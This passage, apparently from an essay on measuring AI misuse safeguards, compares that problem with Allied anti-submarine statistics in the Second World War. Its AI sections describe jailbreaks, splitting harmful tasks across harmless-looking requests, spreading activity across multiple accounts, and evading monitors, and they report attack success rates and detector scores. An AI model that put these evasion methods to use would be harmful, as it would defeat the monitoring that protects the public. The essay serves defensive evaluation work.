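| Cause of the fall | Misuse found by the held-out detector | Planted attacks caught by the monitor |
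|---|---|---|
| Attackers gave up | Less | As many as before |
| Attackers moved to other models | Less | As many as before |
| Attackers learned to evade the monitor | About the same | As many as before |
| The monitor got worse | About the same | Fewer |

The company can't tell from this evidence whether attackers gave up or moved elsewhere, because it can't see them in either case. The held-out detector has to work differently from the monitor, or the same disguise may fool both. For instance, people could read a random sample of conversations. If staff act on what the detector finds, attackers will start to get feedback from it, so the company should change it from time to time.

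Planted attacks would reveal a failing monitor whatever real attackers were doing. If the monitor caught 90 of 100 in March and 60 of the same 100 in April, it had almost certainly got worse, but a fall from nine to six out of ten could easily be chance. Radar crews who knew roughly where to find a dummy Schnorchel did much better than crews on operations, so reviewers should not know which accounts are planted. The planted attacks also need to stay the same for a fair comparison, so we can learn little from them about new methods.

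Automated alarms can detect changes in the requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such alarms on four safety classifiers, pairing each stream of data that changed with one that did not. The alarms detected 91.5 per cent of the changes, but they also went off on 5.6 per cent of the unchanged streams. In 86.8 per cent of the pairs, the alarm went off only for the stream that changed. Even a correct alarm shows only that the requests have changed, and either attackers or thousands of students starting a new term could have caused that.

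### Comparing accounts with and without a new filter

A staggered rollout can separate a filter's effect from the season and other outside changes. The company gives the filter to a random half of accounts first and to the rest later. Suppose the held-out detector initially finds 50 harmful conversations per million in each half, and a month later finds 20 in the half with the filter and 40 in the other. The filter's estimated effect is then a cut from 40 to 20, or 50 per cent. Comparing the filtered half before and after would overstate the cut at 60 per cent, because misuse fell by 20 per cent even without the filter.

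The comparison works only if attackers in one half do not affect misuse in the other. If blocked attackers opened new accounts and raised the unfiltered figure from 40 to 50, the filter would again appear to have cut misuse by 60 per cent, although some of the misuse had only moved to the unfiltered half. If attackers warned one another about the filter, misuse might fall in both halves, and the filter would look less effective than it was. The benefit of Metox could spread in a similar way, because boats without a receiver could cross the Bay in a group with boats that had one.

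A company can reduce this problem by assigning everyone in an organisation or country to the same half, though chance then affects the results more because there are fewer groups. It could also switch the filter on and off for everyone in alternate weeks, as Coastal Command did with radar, but attackers who noticed the pattern could wait for an off week.

Leaving half of all users without a filter that might prevent a serious attack would be hard to justify. A staggered rollout is more acceptable when the existing safeguards stay in place for everyone, or when the company has to introduce the filter gradually anyway. The rollout would also need about 70 harmful conversations across two equal groups to reliably detect a 50 per cent cut, for the same reason that the radar trial needed about 70 contacts. A company may see that many attempts at ordinary cybercrime in a short time, but far fewer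 serious attempts to make a biological weapon.

Anthropic's self-assessment study, published in 2026, used a stronger classifier much like a held-out detector, but it measured how much misuse the method caught, not how attackers responded. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Astra, also published in 2026, come from pre-release tests. Neither result compares real attackers before and after a safeguard changed, though the companies may have made such comparisons without publishing them. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that important gaps remained in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world.

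Companies already change their safeguards often enough to learn from the changes. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, running a held-out detector before and after the change could have helped show whether misuse rose. Keeping the old blocks on a group of accounts for a few more weeks would have made the comparison much stronger.

Analysts at AI companies also need to know about their company's secret sources. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts a month, 40 of them because of tips from the police or other companies. If the tips stop, bans will fall to 60 even if attackers and filters stay the same. The security team may have to keep its sources secret, but it can still label each case as starting with a tip or with a filter. Wartime analysts had no such label for the U-boat positions that came from decoded messages.

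## Estimating the attacks that nobody saw

Labelling each case with its source helps a company understand the attacks it has found, but the attacks it missed have no labels and may be quite different. The Allied navies faced this problem from September 1943, when U-boats began to use an acoustic torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers.

### The torpedoes that missed

Escorts had been hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes because they were small and fast and often headed straight for the U-boat. An acoustic torpedo only had to come close enough to detect the ship's noise, and a fast ship was louder. By the end of 1943 escorts could tow one or two noisemakers about 200 yards behind them. The usual type was a pair of metal bars or pipes that knocked together in the water and made more noise than the ship, so that the torpedo would steer toward them instead.

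*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, counts 51 ships that these torpedoes probably hit. Thirty-two of the ships were escorts or other antisubmarine ships.

| Antisubmarine ships probably hit | Number |
|---|---|
| Towing a noisemaker | 7 |
| Moving at under 9 knots, and therefore quieter | 3 |
| Probably using no countermeasure | 22 |

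Of the ships hit, three times as many had no countermeasure as were towing a noisemaker. This doesn't show that noisemakers worked, because the Allies had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed. If a torpedo ran down while chasing a noisemaker, the ship's crew might never learn that anyone had fired at them. The numbers of torpedoes fired in this table are invented.

| | Ships | Torpedoes fired | Hits | Hit rate |
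|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of totals | Towing a noisemaker | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| | No countermeasure | 110 | 22 | 20% |
| Second set of totals | Towing a noisemaker | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| | No countermeasure | 220 | 22 | 10% |

In the first set, noisemakers cut the hit rate by three-quarters. In the second, torpedoes hit ships with noisemakers two and a half times as often as ships without them. The Allies would have recorded the same 29 hits in both cases.

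The *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (Navy Office, Melbourne, 1944) judged torpedo countermeasures by the hits alone. It reported only two possible cases in which a torpedo had hit a ship that was following the recommended tactics or towing working British twin noisemakers. But it also admitted that many escorts had left their noisemakers unused for a considerable time, because the gear hampered manoeuvres and interfered with sonar. If few ships towed noisemakers, U-boats would have hit few such ships even if the noisemakers were useless.

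Even knowing the number of torpedoes fired would not have been enough to measure how well noisemakers protected ships. The Allies heard that U-boats had orders not to fire acoustic torpedoes near a noisemaker unless they were almost in the target's wake. If crews obeyed, noisemakers prevented some attacks, a benefit that hits per torpedo would leave out but hits per hundred hours spent near U-boats would include.

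Ships with and without noisemakers may also have differed in other ways. In seven of the 14 hits on escorts up to May 1944, nobody had suspected a U-boat until it was within 2,500 yards. Surprise may therefore have distorted this comparison, as it may have distorted the one for guns on merchant ships.

### Prisoners, captured torpedoes and running tests

Analysts could not tell from the list of hits how well noisemakers worked, so they studied the torpedo itself. They began with prisoners' accounts, although few prisoners knew how it operated. In the summer of 1943, prisoners said that its hydrophones (underwater microphones) were along its sides. This was false, but it supported the American assumption that the torpedo could detect sound from all directions and that one noisemaker would be enough. The British thought it might detect sound only from ahead. Such a torpedo could pass over a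 single noisemaker, stop detecting it and then detect the ship in front, so the British planned to tow two noisemakers side by side.

In October a prisoner gave a much better description of an earlier model of the torpedo, and engineers used it to reconstruct the hydrophones. In June 1944, American ships captured the submarine U-505 with two of the newer torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that the torpedo was 42 decibels less sensitive to sound from behind than from its most sensitive direction. The Americans had assumed a difference of at most 30 decibels, so a single noisemaker now seemed less safe.

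Tests with running torpedoes that October were much more encouraging. Engineers observed 20 runs in detail and found that a single noisemaker protected the ship well. The torpedo swung so widely from side to side that it never passed directly over the noisemaker. The engineers worked out only after the war that the noisemaker's loud, uneven clatter had upset the torpedo's steering. If they had relied only on measurements of the hydrophones, they might have replaced a defence that worked.

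But the tests covered only one of two models, and the British suspected that the other might not swing in the same way. The results also depended on where the torpedo came from. One fired from 11 degrees off the ship's bow hit the ship, while three from about 20 degrees missed by at least 100 feet. To turn such results into an overall hit rate, analysts would have needed to know how often U-boats fired from each position.

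Sternhell and Thorndike hoped that German records would fill this gap. The German navy had kept a card for each torpedo fired, but only if the U-boat got home to report. If a U-boat fired at an escort and missed, and the escort then sank it, no card recorded the miss. The cards also lacked some hits, since the Melbourne report lists two warships sunk by U-boats that were themselves destroyed soon afterwards. Analysts could add those hits from Allied records, but not the unrecorded misses.

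### What the attackers believed

The Germans did record how many acoustic torpedoes they fired in the first battle, the attack on convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 from 20 to 24 September. *F.d.U./B.d.U.'s War Log* (1943), the U-boat command's war diary, lists 24 firings, with 13 certain hits and three probable ones. The command believed that its boats had sunk 12 escorts and probably three more.

*The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs* reports that the U-boats sank three escorts and damaged a fourth, HMS *Lagan*, which reached port but was a total loss. Allied analysts attributed the damage to *Lagan* and at least two of the sinkings to acoustic torpedoes. Three or four of the 24 torpedoes therefore hit an escort, while the Germans had counted up to 15 hits.

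The first escort group did not receive twin noisemakers until 17 days after the first reported hit, so this battle gives a rough hit rate of 13 to 17 per cent for ships without them. At that rate, the 22 hits on unprotected ships during the whole war would have taken about 130 to 180 torpedoes. But the estimate is imprecise, because four hits in 24 firings are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 37 per cent. There is no comparable figure for ships towing noisemakers.

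The German crews had little chance to check their claims. The torpedo became live after only 400 metres, so a U-boat usually had to dive after firing to avoid being hit by its own torpedo. The crew could then hear an explosion but could not see what had exploded. Several Allied ships reported explosions in their wakes, which analysts blamed on faulty detonators. A submerged crew could easily have mistaken one of these explosions for a hit.

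The command had reason to doubt the claims, because its boats still met strong escorts two days after they had supposedly sunk seven of them. It decided that the Allies must have brought in reinforcements under cover of fog. The diary records the overall result as "very satisfactory", and Dönitz concluded that attacks on convoys were feasible again.

Later claims were even less reliable. Navy Office, Melbourne compared the tonnage that the German navy and air force claimed to have sunk in early 1944 with the actual losses. The claims were about twice the true figure in January and ten times the true figure in June. Some of the exaggeration may have been propaganda. An analyst who corrected the June claim using January's ratio would still have overestimated the losses fivefold.

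People who try to misuse AI may also misjudge their success. A novice who gets a detailed answer about a difficult subject often cannot tell whether it is correct, so a jailbreak that someone praises online may produce answers that sound right but are wrong. Developers should therefore test a claimed jailbreak themselves, and have experts grade the answers, before they count it as a success. Someone whose jailbreak does work also has good reason to keep quiet about it.

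### Grading attacks on U-boats

The Allies also had to judge attacks on submarines they could not see. *Attacks by Surface Craft*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, describes their grading system. A committee treated all the attacks on one submarine during an engagement as a single incident and graded it from A to J. Analysts then sorted the grades into four groups.

| Group | Grades |
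|---|---|
| Sunk | A: known sunk; B: probably sunk |
| Damaged | C: probably damaged, possibly sunk; D: probably damaged; E: probably slightly damaged |
| Undamaged | F: insufficient evidence of damage; G: no damage |
| Left out of the analysis | H: submarine's presence uncertain; I: not a submarine; J: insufficient evidence to assess |

Leaving out the uncertain cases made attacks look more successful than they were, because many of the H incidents probably did involve a submarine. Suppose 100 incidents have grades from A to G and 20 of them are sinkings, for a success rate of 20 per cent. If another 50 have grade H, and half of those were unsuccessful attacks on real submarines, the true rate is 20 out of 125, or 16 per cent. Including all 50 would lower the rate too far, to 13 per cent. False targets were certainly common. Crews making practice attacks on friendly submarines aimed 24 per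 cent of the attacks at something else, even though they knew that a submarine was nearby.

After the war, the Allies could compare their grades with the enemy's lists of losses. The figures appear in *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-boats and the Results Revealed*, an appendix to the report.

| Submarines | Known sunk (A) | Probably sunk (B) | Total | Enemy's list of losses |
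|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 72 | 7 | 79 | 80 |
| German | 391 | 213 | 604 | 643 |
| Japanese | 38 | 62 | 100 | 123 |

The Allied total of 783 was only about 7 per cent below the 846 on the enemy lists. Those lists also included submarines lost to mines or accidents, which the Allies might not have known about. The figures for the last periods of the war were still incomplete, and the navy later revised them. But the totals agreed much better than they had after the First World War, when the Allies found that they had overestimated the number of U-boats sunk. The Allies demanded stronger evidence from the start of the Second World War.

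The total was more reliable than the individual grades. From July 1940 to March 1941, the committee graded 13 German submarines as known sunk and seven as probably sunk. The German list for those months has only 13 losses, and nobody confirmed the other seven. Over the whole war, U-boats that sank after attacks with lower grades offset mistakes like these. Analysts could therefore use the total to estimate how many U-boats were left, but it was risky to compare two weapons by the number of submarines each had "probably sunk".

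The share of sinkings classed as certain also depended on the enemy's behaviour. Italian crews often surfaced and surrendered, while Japanese crews seldom surfaced. Allied ships in the Pacific also had less time to search for wreckage, and intelligence on Japanese losses was harder to get. As a result, the Allies classed 91 per cent of the Italian sinkings they counted as certain, but only 38 per cent of the Japanese ones. An analyst who used only certain sinkings would have greatly underestimated the results against Japan. Similarly, an AI company that counts only users who openly state a harmful purpose will miss more of the careful attackers than the careless ones.

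### Banned accounts as a sample

Like the list of torpedo hits, a list of banned accounts includes only the cases that someone detected. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The study leaves out other banned accounts because there wasn't enough detail about what their users had done.

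For each account, the researchers summarized the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattack methods. They found 13,873 uses of 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the user posed, the help the model gave and the actual or potential harm. They added the scores because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

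The most common use was preparation. About 67 per cent of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 84 per cent used it for some method of avoiding detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Those 54 averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The number of techniques an account used was a weak guide to its risk. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

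The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI users are moving towards more dangerous operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In this invented example, the attackers do not change.

| Half-year | Medium-risk or higher attackers caught | Low-risk attackers caught | Medium-risk or higher share of bans |
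|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 of 400 | 200 of 600 | 33% |
| Second | 250 of 400 | 200 of 600 | 56% |

Better detection could explain the whole rise only if the company had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement for half a year, but a new detector aimed at dangerous techniques could produce it. Guru and colleagues also cite a small shift from building tools towards exploring victims' networks and removing data. This fits their explanation, but it comes from the same accounts and could have the same bias. Anthropic could test the explanation by running one unchanged detector on stored conversations from both halves of the year.

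The study has other limits as a guide to attackers in general. Choosing accounts with detailed records probably favours heavy users, who have more opportunity to try many techniques, so the median of 16 may be too high for attackers as a whole. Lateral movement may be rare among the banned accounts because few attackers use Claude for it, or because those who do are better at hiding. The link between lateral movement and high risk is partly a result of the scoring, which gives such techniques a high weight. The study counts accounts, so someone who opened five could appear five times.

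The study's 832 cases still show that people used Claude for every main stage of a cyberattack, which is enough reason to build defences for each stage. The percentages describe the accounts that Anthropic caught and selected. They would apply to all attackers only if every kind were equally likely to end up in the sample.

### Harm spread over many requests

Some misuse is hard to catch because no single request looks harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT several questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, without directly asking how to build a bomb. These questions attracted attention because the attack took place, and if the attacker had given up, the conversation would probably have looked like any other.

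To study such misuse, the researchers needed questions that a protected model would refuse and that an attacker could not answer without the model's help. They had a model write 4,800 candidates and kept those that several strong models answered the same way, models with safety training refused, and weaker models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

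They then compared ordinary jailbreaks with attacks that split a task across several harmless-looking requests. Each figure below is the share of the biology questions that the attacker answered correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were guesses.

| Protected model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Spread over several requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
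| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Spreading the task out made the most difference for GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with jailbreaks would have missed the more serious weakness. These models are now old, but the same comparison would be useful for newer ones.

The researchers also tested whether a defender could detect these attacks. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. As released, a small classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the spread-out requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

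Brown and colleagues then tried a defence that looked across a user's requests. It kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400, and a model judged them together. A simpler version looked only at the latest requests and could miss earlier warning signs.

| Detector | Single requests | Across a user's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
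| Larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Looking at the whole history helped the larger model much more than the small one. But with a score of 0.86, an average of 14 per cent of harmless users still look more suspicious than an attacker. False positives also rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of an attacker's history.

The harmless users in this test were especially hard to clear because their requests were also drawn from biology and cybersecurity questions. Most real users ask about other things and would be easier to clear. But the researchers simulated the users and assumed that a company could connect all of a person's requests. Someone with several accounts could appear as several less suspicious users, and a list of banned accounts would then understate this kind of misuse even more.

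### Estimating the total from two detectors

A company can sometimes estimate how many attackers it has missed by comparing two detectors that work independently. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group and count how many are marked. If a fifth of the second group are marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

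Suppose an automated filter finds 120 accounts that are misusing a model in one month. Investigators who have not seen the filter's results examine accounts in a different way and find 50, of which 20 are also on the filter's list. The filter therefore found 40 per cent of the investigators' accounts. If it found the same share of all misusing accounts, its 120 are 40 per cent of the total. In general,

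N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector found and m is the number that both found. Here the estimate is 120 × 50 / 20, or 300. The two detectors together found 150 different accounts, so about 150 more remain unseen.

With an overlap of 20, the 95 per cent range runs from roughly 210 to 380 accounts. The uncertainty grows quickly as the overlap shrinks. If the detectors had only two accounts in common, the estimate would be 3,000, but one more shared account would lower it to 2,000 and one fewer would raise it to 6,000.

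The calculation assumes that an account found by one detector is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, both may find careless attackers more easily. Suppose there are 200 careless attackers and 400 careful ones, and that each detector independently finds half of the careless group and 5 per cent of the careful group. Each finds 120 accounts, including about 51 that the other also finds. The estimate is 120 × 120 / 51, or about 280, although there are 600 attackers. The two judges in Yang's test often missed the same dangerous actions, so using them as the detectors would cause a similar error.

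The estimate can also be too high. If the filter bans accounts before investigators can look at them, the overlap will be artificially small. The company can avoid this by giving investigators the stored records of all accounts, including banned ones, without showing which ones the filter flagged. False positives also inflate the estimate. If 30 of the filter's 120 accounts were harmless and the investigators flagged none of them, the correct estimate would be 90 × 50 / 20, or 225.

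The company must also recognise when two accounts belong to the same person, or else treat the result as an estimate of accounts rather than people. Both detectors should cover the same period, because attackers who arrive or leave in between can distort the overlap. With three or more detectors, analysts can check for some kinds of dependence, but they still cannot account for attackers whom none of the detectors can find.

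Anthropic's 832 accounts came from automated safeguards and investigators, but these sources can't be used as the two lists because the study does not report how many accounts both found. Investigators may well have started from automated flags, which would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Reviewing a random sample of accounts would give a better second list, because selection would not depend on how suspicious an account looked. For rare kinds of misuse, the sample would have to be very large. If one account in 100,000 were planning a serious attack, reviewers would need to examine a million accounts to expect ten such accounts among them, and they would still have to recognise them.

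## Counting what attackers give up and where they go

A company may also find few attackers because evading its safeguards makes an attack hardly worth carrying out. The Allies reached this position late in 1943. They sank 46 enemy submarines around the world in July, the most of any month in the war, but only seven in December. The number of ships sunk by submarines also fell, from 44 to 13, so an analyst who counted only submarines sunk would have wrongly concluded that the defence was collapsing. About 60 U-boats were at sea in the Atlantic that December, more than half of them in the area of the North Atlantic convoys, but they sank no ships there.

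*Sixth Period*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, explains that the U-boat command had by then put survival ahead of sinking ships. The boats stayed submerged all day, so aircraft seldom caught them, but as a result the boats seldom intercepted a convoy.

### Ships sunk per month at sea

More U-boats at sea usually sink more ships, so the analysts divided ships sunk by the months U-boats spent at sea. These figures are averages for the Atlantic.

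| Period | U-boats at sea | Ships sunk per U-boat per month | Months at sea before loss | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January – September 1942 | 57 | 1.5 | 13 | 19 |
| October 1942 – June 1943 | 104 | 0.55 | 8 | 4.5 |
| July 1943 – May 1944 | 61 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.5 |
| June 1944 – April 1945 | 39 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

By the third period, the sinking rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its level in the first. Submergence can explain only part of this fall, because the rate had already dropped by almost two-thirds while the boats were still attacking on the surface. From mid-1943 the Germans were also waiting for new submarines with much higher underwater speeds, and until these arrived they were content to preserve their fleet and tie down Allied forces. The low rate therefore reflects the Germans' reluctance to attack as well as the difficulty of attacking.

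Losses in two failed offensives suggest the scale of the losses that U-boats avoided by staying submerged. In July 1943 about 85 U-boats were at sea in the Atlantic, and the Allies sank 37. In October about 75 were at sea, and the Allies sank 25. Over the whole period, the Allies sank an average of 16 a month.

### The price of staying submerged

*Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* describes the U-boats' successive changes as mostly "a series of concessions" to aircraft with radar. The boats gained considerable safety from the aircraft but lost much of their mobility and power to attack.

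In November 1943, for example, the Germans placed small groups of boats about a day's run apart along a convoy's expected course. A submerged boat could not keep up with a convoy, so each group had only one night to attack before the ships moved on. The groups depended on German aircraft to find the convoys. The Germans tried this against four convoys sailing north from Gibraltar, sinking one ship and losing several U-boats.

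The Schnorchel made boats much harder for radar to find, but it had drawbacks. *Seventh Period*, the chapter on the last 11 months of the war in Europe, reports that a boat using one could travel at about 6 knots, too slow to keep up with even a 7-knot convoy. The crew could not see as well through the periscope, and the noise of the diesels made the hydrophones practically useless, so crews stopped the engines every 15 to 30 minutes to listen. Fumes and changes in air pressure also tired them. Once in its patrol area, a boat often lay on the seabed beneath a shipping route and waited for a convoy to pass overhead.

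The change was abrupt after the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944. Many boats at first travelled on the surface, and aircraft sank six in the Biscay area between 7 and 10 June. The boats then began to use their Schnorchels in earnest, and aircraft sank only one more in the Bay and the English Channel that month. Yet while thousands of ships crossed the Channel, the U-boats sank no merchant ships in the invasion area until the last days of June, when they sank five. Counting only the U-boats sunk misses this and makes the air patrols look almost useless. The patrols were not solely responsible, however, because 54 escort ships were also guarding the western approaches.

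The boats' average life at sea still fell from four months to three, because they now had to wait in crowded coastal waters where escorts could find them. In January 1945 Allied aircraft sank no U-boats, but surface ships sank four off the British coast. A tester who measured only how well the boats evaded aircraft would have missed this danger. Similarly, someone who avoids an AI company's filter by spreading a task over many more requests may give the staff who review accounts more to notice.

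The Germans may also have given up more than they needed to by using the Schnorchel. *Seventh Period* judges that U-boats would probably have sunk considerably more ships by operating on the surface with the Tunis search receiver, but the crews had lost faith in their technical experts. How much attackers give up therefore depends partly on how strong they believe a defence is, and a developer that relies on their caution could lose that protection once they learn the defence is weaker than they thought.

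### Reading a patrol with few contacts

On patrols off Morocco, crews made far fewer contacts near land than the analysts' formula predicted. This may be another case where a low count was a sign of success. *Offensive Search* gives figures for four distances from the aircraft's bases.

| Distance from base (miles) | Expected contacts | Actual contacts | Share made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 83 | 5 | 6% |
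| 200–400 | 58 | 5 | 9% |
| 400–600 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 600–800 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Within 400 miles of the bases, crews made 7 per cent of the expected contacts, compared with 32 per cent further out, probably because U-boats within that range spent much of their time submerged. The analysts assumed a sweep width of 5 miles, which may be wrong, but an error would change both percentages by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

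The analysts' figures for crossing the Bay of Biscay suggest how much this caution could have slowed the boats. A boat that spent half its time on the surface averaged about 7 knots, and one that spent a tenth of its time there averaged 2.4. If the boats far from Morocco behaved like the faster one and those near the coast like the slower one, aircraft would make about five times as many contacts per boat far out, close to the difference in the table. The boats near the coast would cover only about a third as much distance each day.

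But aircraft may make few contacts either because U-boats are cautious or because aircrews are careless, and the number of contacts alone doesn't show which. If U-boats also sink few ships in the same waters, the patrols may be working by keeping the boats submerged. If the U-boats are sinking many ships there, the patrols are failing. The Moroccan table has no figures for ship losses, so it isn't enough to show that the patrols worked.

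### From the American coast to the Caribbean

A patrol can also make few contacts because the enemy has gone elsewhere. In December 1941 Germany lost four U-boats attacking convoy HG 76 and sank only two of its merchant ships. The next month the U-boats moved to the American coast, where most ships sailed alone. *Fourth Period*, the chapter on the first nine months of 1942, describes how they kept moving from one weakly defended area to the next.

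In March U-boats sank more than 150,000 tons of shipping in the Eastern Sea Frontier, the American command that covered most of the east coast. The US Navy began to run convoys there in the middle of May, and the tonnage sunk that month fell to 23,000. Losses in that area had dropped by about 85 per cent, but the boats had moved to the Gulf of Mexico, where an average of only four boats sank 41 ships in May. That is about ten ships per boat per month, nearly four times the average for American waters in the first half of the year. Losses in the Caribbean also rose, and worldwide losses to submarines reached a new high of 604,000 tons.

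Displacement caused only part of the increase. The number of U-boats was growing, so total losses might have risen even if no U-boats had moved from the east coast. The east coast convoys saved ships, but counting losses only there greatly exaggerates the convoys' effect on the whole campaign.

The result improved when convoys covered more of the routes the U-boats might turn to. The next table compares the whole area under American strategic control before and after that change. About 600 ships were at sea there throughout.

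| | January – June 1942 | July – September 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| U-boats in the area | 30 | 50 |
| Share of ships in convoy | 40% | 80% |
| Monthly loss rate in convoy | 4% | 6% |
| Monthly loss rate sailing alone | 20% | 33% |
| Ships sunk per U-boat per month | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Sailing became more dangerous both in convoy and alone, but the overall loss rate fell from 13.6 per cent a month in the first half of the year (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 20) to 11.4 per cent in the next three months (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 33). It fell because many ships had switched from sailing alone to sailing in convoy, which was safer. An analyst who looked only at convoys would have seen their loss rate rise by half and might have concluded that convoys were failing.

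If the share of ships in convoy had stayed at 40 per cent and the later loss rates had applied, the U-boats would have sunk about 133 ships a month instead of about 68. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of putting more ships in convoy. The loss rate for ships sailing alone may have risen because there were fewer of them, so more U-boats were chasing each one. If more ships had sailed alone, the U-boats would have had to divide their attacks among them.

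The U-boats then went back to the middle of the North Atlantic. *The Return of the Wolf Packs*, a history of the battle for convoy ON 113, explains that American waters were too far from the French bases, and too close to Allied airfields, for large packs to attack the new convoys. Packs could still gather between Iceland and Newfoundland, beyond the reach of air cover. In July 1943, after their defeat in the mid-Atlantic, the boats tried their old hunting grounds again. About 15 of them sank 19 ships in the Caribbean and off Brazil, but aircraft sank nine of the boats. Displacement now helped the Germans much less because the Allies had strengthened their defences in so many of the places where the boats could go.

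### Dönitz's tonnage measure

Dönitz decided where to send his boats partly by the average tonnage each boat sank per day at sea. In the spring of 1942 he recorded 209 tons a day for January, 378 for February, 409 for March and 412 for April. He planned to keep boats off America as long as they stayed productive there.

This was a sensible way to compare distant areas because it counted every day at sea, including the long voyage. A distant area scored well only if boats sank enough there to make up for the travel time. Dönitz also used the measure to work out how much shipping he gave up by committing boats elsewhere. Ten boats operating from Norway could each have sunk about 400 tons a day in the Atlantic, so keeping them in the north reduced sinkings by about 120,000 tons a month.

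The measure was less useful for predicting what would happen next. The average off America came from boats hunting ships that mostly sailed alone, so it could not show how boats would do once those ships joined convoys. From July to September 1942, boats in American waters still sank an average of 1.4 ships each per month, but over the next nine months the average for the whole Atlantic was only 0.55. Dönitz may still have been right to leave, because the rate in American waters would probably have kept falling as the defences there improved.

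The daily average also left out the boats he lost. A boat that sinks 400 tons a day for 13 months does far more damage than one that does so for three months, but both have the same daily average.

The most serious omission was how fast the Allies were building ships. Dönitz thought all the Axis forces together had to sink 700,000 tons a month in 1942 to keep pace. *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II* puts actual losses from all causes at 704,000 tons a month from January to September, and construction at only 515,000. By this test, the campaign was succeeding. For 1943 he expected the Allies to build 10.4 million tons, or about 870,000 a month. But they averaged 1,026,000 tons a month from October 1942 to June 1943, and built even more after that.

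To match that construction by themselves, the 104 U-boats at sea in the Atlantic would each have had to sink about 9,900 tons a month. They sank about 3,300 tons each. Even the 8,000 tons a month that each boat averaged in 1942, their best year since 1941, would not have been enough.

Dönitz later seems to have overstated the decline in his own measure. In *The Conduct of the War at Sea*, Dönitz (1946) wrote that each boat's daily tonnage in 1942 was only about a tenth of the 1940 figure. American figures suggest a much smaller fall. From July 1940 to March 1941, each boat sank about four ships a month, or roughly 700 tons a day at the average size of the ships sunk. In the first nine months of 1942, each boat sank about 270 tons a day, more than a third of the earlier rate.

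### What remains after a jailbreak

Working around an AI model's safeguards can also make misuse less effective. The model may give worse answers to a disguised request than to a plain one, or the attacker may have to do more of the work. Testers can measure this loss by giving the same questions to a version of the model without safeguards and comparing the scores.

Brown and colleagues' biology questions give a rough idea of the size of this loss in 2025. Several strong models had agreed on the answers, so a strong model without safeguards should have got nearly all of them right. Even with the best attack on each model, attackers lost about half of the correct answers on GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about a tenth on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

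These percentages combine refusals with wrong answers, which affect attackers differently. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right without safeguards. With safeguards, it answers 50 questions under one attack and gets 45 right. Under another attack, it answers all 100 and also gets 45 right, so both attacks score 45 per cent. After the first attack, the attacker can see which answers are missing and try those questions again. The second attack leaves the attacker with 55 wrong answers, and they may not know which ones are wrong.

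Wrong answers hinder an attacker most when a task has many steps. If each of ten steps independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the whole task has a 35 per cent chance of being right. Lowering the chance for each step to 80 per cent cuts this to 11 per cent. Wrong answers hinder the attacker less when each step is easy to check. A program that doesn't work usually fails at once, so worse answers probably hinder a cyberattack less than laboratory work, where a mistake may take weeks to discover.

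It is less clear whether the loss persists in stronger models. Brown and colleagues' three models differ in their safeguards as well as their ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of ability. Some of the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks left GPT-5.6 able to carry out long cybersecurity tasks, which is a reason not to assume that the loss persists, but measuring it would require running the same tasks without safeguards.

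Developers could study this by putting harmless questions with known answers into the form a jailbreak requires and giving them to models of varying capability. Any fall in accuracy would come from the form of the request, since the models would have no reason to refuse.

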